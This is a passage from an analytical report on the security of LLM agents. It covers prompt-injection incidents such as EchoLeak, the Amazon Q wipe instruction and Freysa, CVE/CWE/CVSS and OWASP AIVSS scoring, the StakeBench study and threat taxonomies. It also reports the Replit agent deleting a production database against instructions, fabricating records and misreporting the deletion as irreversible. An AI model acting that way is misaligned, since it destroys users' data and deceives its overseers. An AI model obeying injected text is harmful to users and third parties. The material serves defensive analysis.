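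Labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile web page unintentionally marks it as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that in FIDES, another system that labels data, a label defaults to "trusted" if the developer forgets to set it.

Memory makes labelling harder. If the mail assistant saves a note based on a stranger's email, the note must still count as untrusted when the assistant reads it a month later. *SPA* (2026) extends labelling to agents that keep working across several requests. It explains the two kinds of label, both decades old. Confidentiality labels restrict where sensitive data can go, and integrity labels stop untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. In one common design, the system combines the labels of everything the planner has seen and checks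 each later tool call against the combined label. An agent that has read one hostile email and one secret contract can then do very little until somebody clears its context.

Small leaks can remain even when every check works. Suppose the user tells the assistant to forward a contract to a colleague only if it contains a penalty clause. Anyone who can see whether the email was sent learns something about the contract without seeing any of its text. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels in their own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives a mathematical account of these designs, notes that most methods of controlling information tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, which is one yes-or-no answer. That is probably acceptable for a penalty clause, but less so if an attacker could repeat the request with a different question each time.

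Labels have a cruder problem with accidental leaks, which is that they can block harmless information too. If Tom's email about his chemotherapy is labelled "manager only", the system will block a draft that mentions his treatment, but it may also block "Tom is unavailable on Friday" because that fact came from the same email. Somebody has to decide when information can lose its label, and a careless decision brings the leak back. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from agents, mentions a branch of research that measures how much a message reveals, not just whether it reveals anything. That would suit Tom's case better, although the amount of information revealed is still a poor guide to how much he would mind.

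### Ordinary flaws in agent software

Existing ideas about software security explain much of what goes wrong with agents. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. Microsoft singles out one of them, CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker run code on a user's computer after a single click by hijacking a connection between the browser and the agent. People created more than 2,100 agents with the software within 48 hours of its release. OpenClaw's marketplace also had a problem that app stores have had for years: it contained 336 malicious add-ons, including programs that posed as trading bots and stole passwords.

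The public CVE catalogue added 99 flaws in MCP-related software during 2025, but Microsoft does not break them down by cause, so the figure does not show how many were ordinary coding errors and how many involved hostile text in a tool's description. The catalogue is also designed for flaws in particular products, which makes it more likely to include ordinary coding errors. Neither count, 99 or 512, measures how serious the flaws were.

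The Claude for Chrome extension's failure to check for forged clicks was an ordinary software mistake. Constantin reports that six lines of code were enough to forge a click. Nobody had to mislead the model, and a programmer can add the missing check. The consequences were unusual, however, because the forged click set off an agent that could read the user's email.

EchoLeak combined both kinds of fault. The model followed instructions in an email, which no patch can rule out. The stolen data then got out through two ordinary faults, a gap in a link filter and a trusted service that fetched outside addresses. Fixing either one would have stopped this attack, though the model would have stayed as easy to fool. Companies therefore have good reason to keep up with routine security work on agents. But even if OpenClaw's developers fixed all 512 vulnerabilities, an OpenClaw agent that read its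 owner's email could still follow a stranger's instructions.

### Permission, evidence and repair

Access controls are built to stop people from doing things they have no permission to do, so all three threats can get past them when the harmful action is permitted. A hijacked mail assistant uses permissions its user gave it, the draft about Tom's treatment broke no access rule, and a person who approves a fraudulent payment is authorized to approve payments.

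Investigators therefore need more than a record of who opened what. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning. Looking for repeated failures works better for hijacking than for the other two threats, since an accidental leak may happen only once and an inattentive click looks the same in a log as a careful one. Complete logs would also contain the private data that the company is trying to protect.

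| | Typical SQL injection | Goal hijacking | Data leakage | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | A line of code that joins input to a command | The model, which can mistake data for instructions, and the permissions around it | Often a decision about what the agent can read, remember and pass on; sometimes a bug | The gap between a person's confidence and the agent's reliability; perhaps no software defect |
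| Repeatability | The same input works every time until the code changes | The same attack can work on one run and fail on the next | A technical route may work every time; an accidental disclosure may appear in one run out of many | Varies between people, and with how tired or busy they are |
| Patching | A parameterised query removes the flaw | Training lowers the success rate; limits outside the model reduce the damage | A patch can close a route, but cannot settle which disclosures are appropriate | Fewer requests and better evidence help; there may be no code to correct |
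| Authorisation | The attacker runs commands without any right to | The agent acts within its permissions | Every access may be allowed | An authorised person approves the action |
| Detection | Odd commands may appear in the database's logs | Investigators need to see what the agent read as well as what it did | Access logs can look normal, so somebody has to judge the content | The log shows a valid approval |

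## Recording agent flaws and scoring their severity

Three public systems help people deal with flaws in ordinary software. CVE gives each flaw an identifier, so that the vendor and its customers know they are discussing the same one. MITRE's CWE catalogue sorts flaws by the kind of weakness behind them. CVSS rates their severity from 0 to 10. All three were applied to EchoLeak, the attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data, but none fitted it well.

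| System | What it records | What its design takes for granted | Where agents cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in one product | Somebody can name the affected product and repair it | The flaw may depend on which model the product runs, and the general weakness outlasts the repair |
| CWE | A kind of weakness | A flaw has a cause that can be separated from the attack | The same words, "prompt injection", describe both |
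| CVSS | Technical severity | An attack has predictable effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability | The effects depend on what the agent can do and on whether the model obeys this time |

Microsoft is one of the organisations that can issue CVE identifiers, so it issued EchoLeak's itself. Version numbers are usually the most useful part of a record, because administrators use them to decide whether to update. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record, gives no version and marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", since Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. The identifier covers the particular route by which data escaped, and a CVE record has no field for noting that the model could still treat an email as an instruction after the repair.

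### EchoLeak's two scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 ("critical"), according to the record's history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, scored it at 7.5 ("high"). The security company Intruder lists the inputs behind the NVD's score on its page *CVE-2025-32711*. Microsoft and the NVD both used CVSS version 3.1 and disagreed on only two of the eight inputs.

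| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack comes from | Network | Network |
| Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | None |
| Action needed from a user | None | None |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | **Low** | **None** |
| Harm to availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

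The formula turns each input into a number. The first four give an "exploitability" value, which is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

High harm to confidentiality counts as 0.56. With no other harm and an unchanged scope, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 to get the impact, adds exploitability, and rounds up to one decimal place. For the NVD's inputs:

0.56 × 6.42 = 3.595
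3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft also counted low harm to integrity, which is worth 0.22. The formula combines the two harms as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.657. A changed scope then brings in a different impact formula, which gives 4.717 here, and multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which rounds up to 9.3

Changing only the scope in the NVD's version would give a score of 8.6, and changing only integrity would give 8.2. Scope therefore affects the score more, and it is also harder to judge. Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. The flaw was in Copilot and the stolen data was in mailboxes and files, which supports Microsoft's reading. But Copilot could open only what the employee could open, so one could also argue that no boundary between authorities was crossed. This is the confused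 deputy problem again, and CVSS 3.1 allows only two values for scope, changed or unchanged. On integrity, the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer, but no files changed.

Microsoft hasn't scored every Copilot flaw this way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later disclosure flaw with the same inputs and 9.3 score that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) describes another with the inputs the NVD used for EchoLeak and a score of 7.5. Microsoft still labeled the severity of both "critical". The scores may differ because the flaws do, but the public descriptions are too short for a customer to check.

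Both organisations recorded the user interaction required as "none", which is also questionable, because the theft happened only after the employee asked Copilot a question. If that counts as interaction, Microsoft's score drops to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. But an employee who uses Copilot every day will ask something sooner or later, so "none" gives a better idea of the danger. The formula lowers the score of an attack that needs a person's help because people are assumed not to always give it. For an agent whose user approves nearly everything, that reduction is probably too large.

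### Which CWE entry fits?

Prompt injection has had its own CWE entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. But MITRE advises that another entry may fit better if the problem came from outside material the product had no good reason to trust, as in indirect prompt injection. Indirect injection is the form that matters most for agents, so CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for a flaw exploited through a hostile email.

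People who file records have handled this inconsistently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that EchoLeak was first filed under CWE-77, command injection. By November 2026 it was under CWE-74, the even broader entry for injection of any kind. A flaw in GitLab, a service for storing code, let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists that flaw under the specific entry, so a search for CWE-1427 would find the GitLab leak but miss EchoLeak.

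The search would also find flaws that have nothing to do with language models. In December 2026 *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, listed 32 records under the entry, including one about IBM's operating system loading the wrong library. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* includes another unrelated flaw, in how Johnson Controls software searches for files. The whole CVE list had about 327,000 records earlier in the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so fewer than one in 10,000 carries the label. That share reflects labelling more than how common prompt injection is. A proper count requires sorting the records independently, as Maugeri (2025) did with a system of several AI agents in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*.

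CWE-1427's guidance on repair is also optimistic, because it rates sanitising users' input as highly effective. In its first example, a program expects the number of a CWE entry, an attacker adds an instruction after the number, and the developer fixes the flaw by rejecting anything except "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because the input has a fixed format, which a customer's email lacks. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested on free text mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

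Other entries cover parts of the problem. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an April 2026 selection from the catalogue, lists 17 entries, only four of them specific to AI. Those four include CWE-1427 and CWE-1426, which covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output. "Excessive agency" appears as another name for CWE-250, an old entry about running with unnecessary privileges. The mail assistant's freedom to write to any address could be recorded under CWE-250, and a file search that ignores permissions under CWE-862, missing authorisation.

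MITRE concedes that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses they exploit. It also doubts that the distinction between control and data is as fundamental as AI researchers think, since most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour regardless of its cause. Classifying flaws by behaviour is sensible for a catalogue, but it doesn't tell a developer whether a flaw can be repaired, which was David C's reason for stressing the distinction. CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October, with 956 weaknesses and, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), a way to record the stages of an AI product's life. Its change to CWE-1427 was to the examples.

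### Flaws in products and behaviour of models

A flaw can receive a CVE identifier only if it is a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) quotes the CVE programme's definition, which requires a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component. The problem must come from an exploitable weakness, and exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that writes an insulting poem would usually not meet the last requirement.

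In October 2025 the CVE programme's AI working group gave the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should get CVE identifiers. The group said most of these problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025), which issues identifiers for its own products, limits them to technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

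NVIDIA goes further and argues that models should almost never get a CVE. Any model that people can query without restriction is open to certain attacks, so a CVE for one model would describe a weakness that all such models share and give nobody anything to fix. NVIDIA argues that CVEs belong to the applications and frameworks around the model.

That is right about the general weakness, but models differ in ways that customers can act on. In November 2026, Amazon published a record of a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted programming tool. According to CIRCL's copy, an outsider could run commands in a customer's environment when the agent repeated crafted content, "in combination with agents running specific models". The copy lists five such models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon repaired the product, so the record still fits NVIDIA's rule. But before the repair, a customer could presumably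 have lowered the risk by choosing another model.

Kiro's flaw also has two scores, both from Amazon: 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.5 under the newer 4.0. Version 4.0 adds an input for whether certain conditions must hold before an attack can work, and Amazon marked such conditions as present. Dependence on a particular model is a plausible example of such a condition. But the input is only a yes or no, so it cannot record differences in success rate, such as 5% of attempts with one model and 40% with another.

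### Could over-trust get an entry?

If over-trust means a person's habit of believing an agent, it almost certainly cannot be recorded as a CVE, because the user is not a component of the product and no vendor can issue an update for them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a wider category, "flaw", for unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope. This would not help much either, because the model may be behaving exactly as intended when a user approves the fortieth draft without reading it.

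Defects that mislead the user or remove their chance to object are different. An August 2026 record in GCVE's *CWE-1427* describes a prompt injection that bypassed the consent check on a command tool in Amazon's Strands Agents software. The approval step itself failed, so a more attentive user could not have prevented it. If the mail assistant's approval window hid the attachment, that defect could probably get an identifier too. CWE has long had an entry, CWE-451, for interfaces that misrepresent critical information.

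A window that displays eighty accurate requests a day is hard to classify as a vulnerability. Nothing in it is false, and the user could in principle read every request. CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability includes causes in design, so one could argue that a product that makes careful review impossible is defective. But someone would have to decide how many requests are too many, and the answer would differ between an accountant and a programmer. The public lists will therefore include some causes of over-trust but little of over-trust itself, and a company that ranks its risks by counting CVEs will underrate over-trust.

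### OWASP's score for agents

CVSS rates the flaw and takes little account of what an agent could do with it. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add this. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest version on 19 March. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and moves it part of the way towards 10, depending on ten characteristics of the agent:

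uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each risk factor is 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, validated protection. Where nothing better is known, OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.

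Suppose a hostile email gets the mail assistant to send a contract to a thief and false bank details to customers. The attack comes over the network, is difficult to carry out, needs no account, and works only when the user asks the assistant to deal with the mail. It seriously harms confidentiality and integrity. OWASP scores this combination of inputs at 7.4 in an example about a faked identity, so this example uses 7.4 too. The table gives scores for the assistant as it is now, when it asks before sending, and for the same assistant with permission to send without asking. The values are a matter of judgement, and others could reasonably choose differently.

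| Factor | What earns 0, 0.5 or 1, shortened | Asks first | Sends unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves everything; acts alone where little is at stake; acts alone in live systems | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Read-only or none; mixed but tightly limited; broad and powerful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Does not control the agent; used for questions only; drives the tools | 1 | 1 |
| Context | None; narrow signals; broad signals drive decisions | 1 | 1 |
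| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour; limited variation; high variation with weak limits | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable; partial logs; little visibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory; memory within a session; memory across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Fixed account; limited switching; takes on roles freely | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone; one or two known partners; complex networks | 0 | 0 |
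| Self-modification | Fixed; can change its own prompts or settings; can change tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | 6 |

For the assistant that asks first:

(10 − 7.4) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.261
7.4 + 1.261 = 8.661, or 8.7

For the assistant that sends unasked:

(10 − 7.4) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.513
7.4 + 1.513 = 8.913, or 8.9

Both results are "high", and OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent. By this scoring, removing the user's only chance to stop the theft does not change how urgently the company should act.

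### Objections to the weights

The result follows from giving every factor the same weight. Moving one factor from 0 to 1 closes at most a tenth of the gap to 10, so no single factor can change the score much. The scoring also adds the factors together, although in practice they depend on each other. Autonomy is harmless in an agent with no tools, and a powerful tool is much less dangerous if a person actually checks each use.

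An assessor could instead count the approval button as a mitigation. Partial protection would lower the first score to 7.2 (8.661 × 0.83), and strong protection would lower it to 5.8, which is "medium". That choice changes the score far more than the autonomy factor does, and it counts the button twice, once as low autonomy and once as protection. Microsoft's testers got round approval steps so consistently that "strong" would be hard to defend, but the assessor decides which rating to enter in the formula.

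Small disagreements about how to score the factors can also erase the difference between the two versions. The mail assistant scores 0 for self-modification because it can't change its tools or settings. But OWASP gives self-modification a full 1 in its example of an online assistant that an attacker slowly steers towards a new goal, reasoning that the assistant updates its own goal. If the mail assistant's notes are treated the same way, the version that asks first rises to 8.9, the same score as the version that doesn't.

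When a flaw's starting score is high, the agent's factors can raise it only a little. In OWASP's ten worked examples, tool misuse goes from 9.4 to 9.9 with nearly every factor at its maximum. Seven of the ten examples end as "critical" and the other three as "high", which gives a team little help in deciding what to fix first. A flaw with a CVSS score of zero, which harms nothing, would reach 9.7 in an agent with all ten factors at 1.

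OWASP acknowledges some of this. It warns that a step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as a step from 9 to 10 and tells users not to average scores, though its own formula adds and multiplies them. It says the project agreed on the 0.67 for strong protection provisionally and will adjust it when organisations report data. The case for AIVSS is strongest where CVSS scores are low. The gradual steering of the online assistant scores only 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. OWASP sensibly concludes that limiting the agent will help more than patching, though that advice doesn't depend on the score.

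AIVSS includes a list of ten risks, which experts ranked from most to least severe. Goal manipulation is last, though "agent goal hijack" is the first entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents. The AIVSS list has no entry for data leakage or over-trust. Scoring EchoLeak with the AIVSS formula would take further work, because AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 and both published scores for EchoLeak use CVSS 3.1.

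### Who is harmed

A single severity score also doesn't show who was harmed. If a planted review steers a shopping agent towards one brand of kettle, the user might still get a good kettle, while the makers of better ones lose a sale and the shop's rankings become less trustworthy. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a test called StakeBench to separate these harms. It uses a working copy of an online shop and sorts attacks by whether the victim is the user, a seller or the platform (the shop itself).

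The study created 264 attack cases, such as inducing a purchase, revealing an address, distorting a rating or cancelling an order. It ran each case three times on every combination of two agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 3,168 runs in total. A language model judged whether the attack in each run had succeeded and, if the attack came through web content, whether it had disrupted the user's own task. The judge agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time.

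The table gives the results for attacks planted in web content. The last column is the minimum share of runs in which the attack succeeded and the task stayed intact, calculated from the other two columns. For example, if attacks succeed in 49.5% of runs and the task suffers in 18.5%, that share is at least 31.0%.

| Victim and agent | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted | Succeeded with the task intact, at least |
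|---|---|---|---|
| User, NanoBrowser | 49.5% | 18.5% | 31.0% |
| User, BrowserUse | 50.5% | 18.8% | 31.7% |
| Seller, NanoBrowser | 60.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Seller, BrowserUse | 56.7% | 38.7% | 18.1% |

Wang and colleagues call an attack that succeeds without disturbing the task "stealthy parasitism". Users are its most likely victims here, which is a problem because a user who checks only whether the shopping got done would approve the result. More attacks succeed against sellers, who cannot approve or reject the agent's actions. They did not choose the agent, and they may learn of a cancelled order or a false rating only afterwards, if at all.

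The paper also reports that attacks on other parties almost always harm the platform too. This is partly because the researchers had labelled every such attack in web content as harming the platform in at least one way. StakeBench has no category for losses to the company that supplies the agent, which is distinct from the platform.

Its results do support the point about Kiro that a flaw may belong to a combination of components. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one in BrowserUse. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a score for the model or the agent software alone. The study tested only two models, two agents and one kind of shop, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other products.

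Sorting by victim would change what a company reports about the mail assistant. If a hostile email extracts a customer's contract, CVSS records high harm to confidentiality whether the secrets belong to the company or to the customer. The company can accept a risk to its own secrets, but the customer has no say in that decision. StakeBench would put the two cases in separate rows, but it would not show which is worse, because it counts how often each group is harmed and not how much anybody loses. For example, a leaked home address and a cancelled order for batteries would each count once.

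## Whether the categories hold up in use

StakeBench sorts attacks by who gets hurt, while OWASP's lists for agents mostly sort them by cause. Either can work, depending on what the taxonomy is for. A taxonomy should have a category for every case its users care about, and two people who sort the same incident should choose the same category. The category should also lead them to a defence that would have helped. OWASP has published enough of its own classifications to test its lists against these criteria.

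### Amazon Q and Replit

In July 2025, someone planted a destructive instruction in Amazon Q, an agent that works inside the code editor VS Code. According to OWASP's guide to agents, the instruction told the agent to wipe the user's computer almost to its factory state, and Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, puts the assistant's installs at more than 950,000, but that counts every installation, whether or not it received the bad version.

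The same month, Replit's programming agent deleted a live production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises OWASP's account of the incident.

OWASP has classified both incidents at least three times, in a 2025 version of its incident tracker (*ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*) and in the updated guide and the launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, both published that December.

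| OWASP publication | Amazon Q | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident tracker | T2 Tool misuse and T17 Supply chain | T7 Deceptive behaviour |
| Guide to agents, version 1.1 | T17 Supply chain | T17 Supply chain |
| Launch post for the Top 10 for agents | ASI02 Tool misuse | ASI10 Rogue agents |

The labels for the Amazon Q attack differ because they describe different stages of it. The attacker got in through the supply chain and wanted the agent to misuse its power to delete files. The tracker gives both labels and is the most informative of the three. Goal hijacking could also be defended as a label, because the instruction would have replaced the programmer's task with the attacker's. In Microsoft's taxonomy, "agentic supply chain compromise" fits almost exactly, since it covers outside components that carry hostile instructions in ordinary language.

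The Replit incident is harder to place under T17, which covers harmful components that find their way into an agent. The guide attributes the deletion to poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts, all of which are faults in how Replit had set up its service. A customer could count the whole agent as a bought-in component that turned out to be harmful, but that reading would turn nearly every failure of a purchased product into a supply-chain attack.

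Applying T7 requires a judgement that outsiders can rarely make. OWASP says T7 behaviour differs from hallucination because it comes from the model's reasoning, not from random error. Yet in the guide's account, the agent hallucinates a fake database, which suggests error, and then produces false test results "to hide the failure", which suggests deception. Outsiders would see the same false results whether the cause was error or deception.

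The Top 10 and the guide also use the name "rogue agents" differently. ASI10 in the Top 10 can apply to a single misaligned agent, whereas T13 in the guide covers rogue agents in systems with several agents. Anyone who matched Replit's label across the two lists by name would therefore choose the wrong entry.

None of the seven categories added in version 2.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy describes the Replit incident well, and the older hallucination category covers the invented records but not the deletion. But Microsoft classifies security failures by their effect, so the loss of the database counts as a security failure even without an attacker.

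The tracker also lists an incident much like Replit's. In July 2025 Google's Gemini command-line agent misunderstood instructions about files and wiped a user's directory. The tracker files this under T11, unexpected code execution, which OWASP defines as the work of attackers. Replit's agent destroyed its user's data in the same month, and apparently neither incident involved an attacker, but the tracker labels them differently.

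### When one incident gets seven labels

OWASP later relabelled the tracker's incidents with the Top 10 for agents. Seven incidents show what happened to the number of labels.

| Incident | What happened | Earlier labels | Labels in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email made Copilot leak data | T6 | ASI01, 02, 06 |
| GitHub issue hijack | Text in a public issue made a programming agent leak private code | T6, T12 | ASI01, 02, 06, 07, 08 |
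| Agent-in-the-Middle | A malicious agent advertised itself as trustworthy and intercepted data | T12, T13 | ASI03, 06, 07, 08, 10 |
| Copilot and Cursor | Manipulated suggestions put backdoors into code | T10, T17 | ASI04, 08, 09 |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page made the agent expose private data | T2, T3, T6 | ASI01, 02, 03, 04, 06, 07, 09 |
| AgentSmith | A shared agent stole access keys | T17 | ASI04 |
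| Flowise | Anyone could upload files to the software without logging in | T11 | ASI05 |

The total rose from 12 labels to 25, even though the later list has ten entries instead of seventeen. Using several labels is often right, as with Amazon Q, but labels applied too freely give a designer very little help. The ChatGPT Operator flaw now has seven of the ten, including supply chain and communication between agents, although the tracker's description mentions only one agent and a hostile web page.

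The number of labels given to each incident also affects the statistics. Ten entries in the later version of *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, dated from November 2024 to June 2025, have 31 labels between them. Six of the ten are labelled as goal hijack, which makes it look like the main problem, but goal hijack accounts for only 19% of the labels. A company could accurately report either figure.

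The tracker applies the over-trust label, ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation), to a case in which an agent trusted a person. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to persuade an agent to release its cryptocurrency, despite a rule that it must never approve an outgoing transfer. After 481 failed attempts, one player convinced the agent that its transfer tool approved incoming payments and won about $47,000. The tracker also files the case under goal hijack. No one approved anything out of trust in the agent, so anyone who counted ASI09 labels to estimate how often people trust agents too much would wrongly include Freysa.

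The name of ASI01 has also changed, from "agent behaviour hijack" in entries from September 2025 to "agent goal hijack" in the published list. CAISI's tests show that a program can check an agent's behaviour much more easily than its goal, so the earlier name would probably have led to more consistent sorting.

### Measuring agreement

These examples show that disagreement happens, but not how often. To find out, several people would have to sort the same incidents without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

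kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into goal hijacking, data leakage and over-trust, and agree on 70. If each of them uses the three labels for 60, 20 and 20 incidents, chance alone would produce agreement on

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, or 44%

Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.44) ÷ 0.56, or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because chance alone would produce 44%.

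OWASP's tracker can't supply this figure because each version gives one answer per incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index with more than 7,000 entries, assigns every incident to OWASP's LLM and agent lists, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These labels are useful for searching, but they are weak evidence that any of the lists covers everything, because an incident that fits no category well must still be given the closest one. A proper test of coverage has to let the sorters answer "none of these" and count how often they do.

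### Does the label lead to the right defence?

OWASP lists remedies for each threat, so a team that mislabels a threat can end up choosing the wrong remedies. For T17 it recommends digital signatures, lists of software components, peer review of changes, and sandboxes. A sandbox might have saved the database at Replit, but signatures would not have helped, because nobody had replaced a genuine component with a fake one. The remedies for T7 include human confirmation of high-risk actions, which is probably what a team in Replit's position needed most.

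Signatures would also have been little use to Amazon Q's users, because Amazon published the bad version itself and its signature would have been genuine. The best remedy, and therefore the right label, depends on who is reading. Amazon needed to control who could change its repository, which belongs under supply chain, while a programmer who had installed the extension needed to limit what it could delete, which belongs under tool misuse.

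In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) makes the broader complaint that lists organised by type of attack group together attacks that need different defences. One of Chu's examples is the label "adversarial inputs", which can cover both a mathematically tuned change to a model's input and a poisoned document stored in an agent's memory. The first has to be dealt with in the model and the second in the memory system, but developers can't tell from the shared label where to act.

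Incidents in OWASP's tracker support the complaint. All four of these carry the label ASI01, agent goal hijack:

| Incident | How the attacker redirected the agent | A defence aimed at that route |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email entered the prompt beside internal documents | Keep outside email out of the prompt |
| ElizaOS, a research demonstration | A false memory planted on one platform affected a later request on another | Keep each platform's memory separate |
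| AIXBT, a trading agent | An intruder got into the control panel and queued two fraudulent prompts | Secure the login |
| Freysa | A player redefined what a tool did | Enforce the payment rule in ordinary software |

The attack on AIXBT cost about $106,000, and better resistance to prompt injection might not have prevented it, because the attacker gave orders through the panel that the agent's operators used. A team that looked up "goal hijack" and trained its model to ignore hostile emails would still have left that panel unprotected.

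### Chu's layers

Chu proposes sorting threats by which of seven layers of the system they attack: the model itself, its planning, its memory, its tools, its dealings with other agents, the outside components it relies on, or its governance. A second scale, based on time, separates attacks that work within a single call to the model, within a session, and across sessions. A fourth class on this scale covers problems built into the model through its training and those with no distinct hostile input.

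This is an improvement for the mail assistant. In OWASP's terms, a hostile email that causes an immediate leak and one that plants a note for the assistant to act on next month could both be goal hijacks. In Chu's scheme, the second belongs to the memory layer and works across sessions, so the designer knows to check what the assistant saves. Over-trust fits less well because no layer is named after the person who approves the assistant's actions. Governance seems the closest.

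Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. This is a sound warning against relying on one filter, but many real attacks cross several layers, as Chu acknowledges, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Some defences also work without detecting an attack. A cap on payments or a short list of permitted recipients could have limited the losses from ElizaOS, AIXBT and Freysa. OWASP similarly argues that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the accidental deletion in the Replit case. So one control can limit the damage from attacks under the same label, even when blocking them requires different controls.

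Another advantage of a grid over a numbered list is that it shows where nobody has worked. Chu placed 116 papers on the grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. Slow attacks on the three highest layers make up 6 of the 28 cells (21%) but only 9 of the 144 placements (6.3%).

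The gap is probably real, but Chu's method exaggerates it somewhat. One person did all the coding, and nobody checked whether a second person would agree. The coding rule put ambiguous papers in the lower layer and the faster class, which moves doubtful cases out of the region the survey calls neglected. Chu also relaxed the entry requirements for recent papers in thinly covered areas, which worked in the opposite direction. Chu reports that the share stays below 9% when the coding varies, and claims no more precision than plus or minus one paper for any cell.

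A layer scheme could also have the same problem OWASP had with Amazon Q. The attacker reached the agent's tools through an outside component, so anyone limited to one layer would again have to choose between where the attack entered and where it did harm. Chu avoids this by allowing each paper to be placed in several cells.

### What "8 of 17" measures

Companies and researchers also use OWASP's lists to show how much a product covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, introduces models that inspect text and flag dangerous requests to agents. Its taxonomy has 7 domains, 28 risks and 185 variants. The team reports that the taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 entries in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, 8 of the 17 threats in the guide to agents, and 6 of the 10 entries in the Top 10 for agents.

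The same taxonomy produced the whole spread from 47% to 80%, so the spread reflects the lists as much as the product. The models check only a single request or response, so they leave out threats between agents, design matters such as audit logs and supply chains, and model weaknesses such as hallucination. The percentage is lower for a list that counts three threats between agents separately than it would be if the list merged them. The team is open about this scope, and a buyer can use the counts to see which subjects need some other protection.

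Counts of covered entries do not show how many attacks the product would stop, because each entry counts once whether it accounts for half of a company's incidents or none of them. An attack may also be detectable even if it is filed under an entry that the taxonomy leaves out. SingGuard leaves out supply-chain integrity, for example, but the instruction planted in Amazon Q was ordinary text, and a filter might have recognised it if the text had passed through it.

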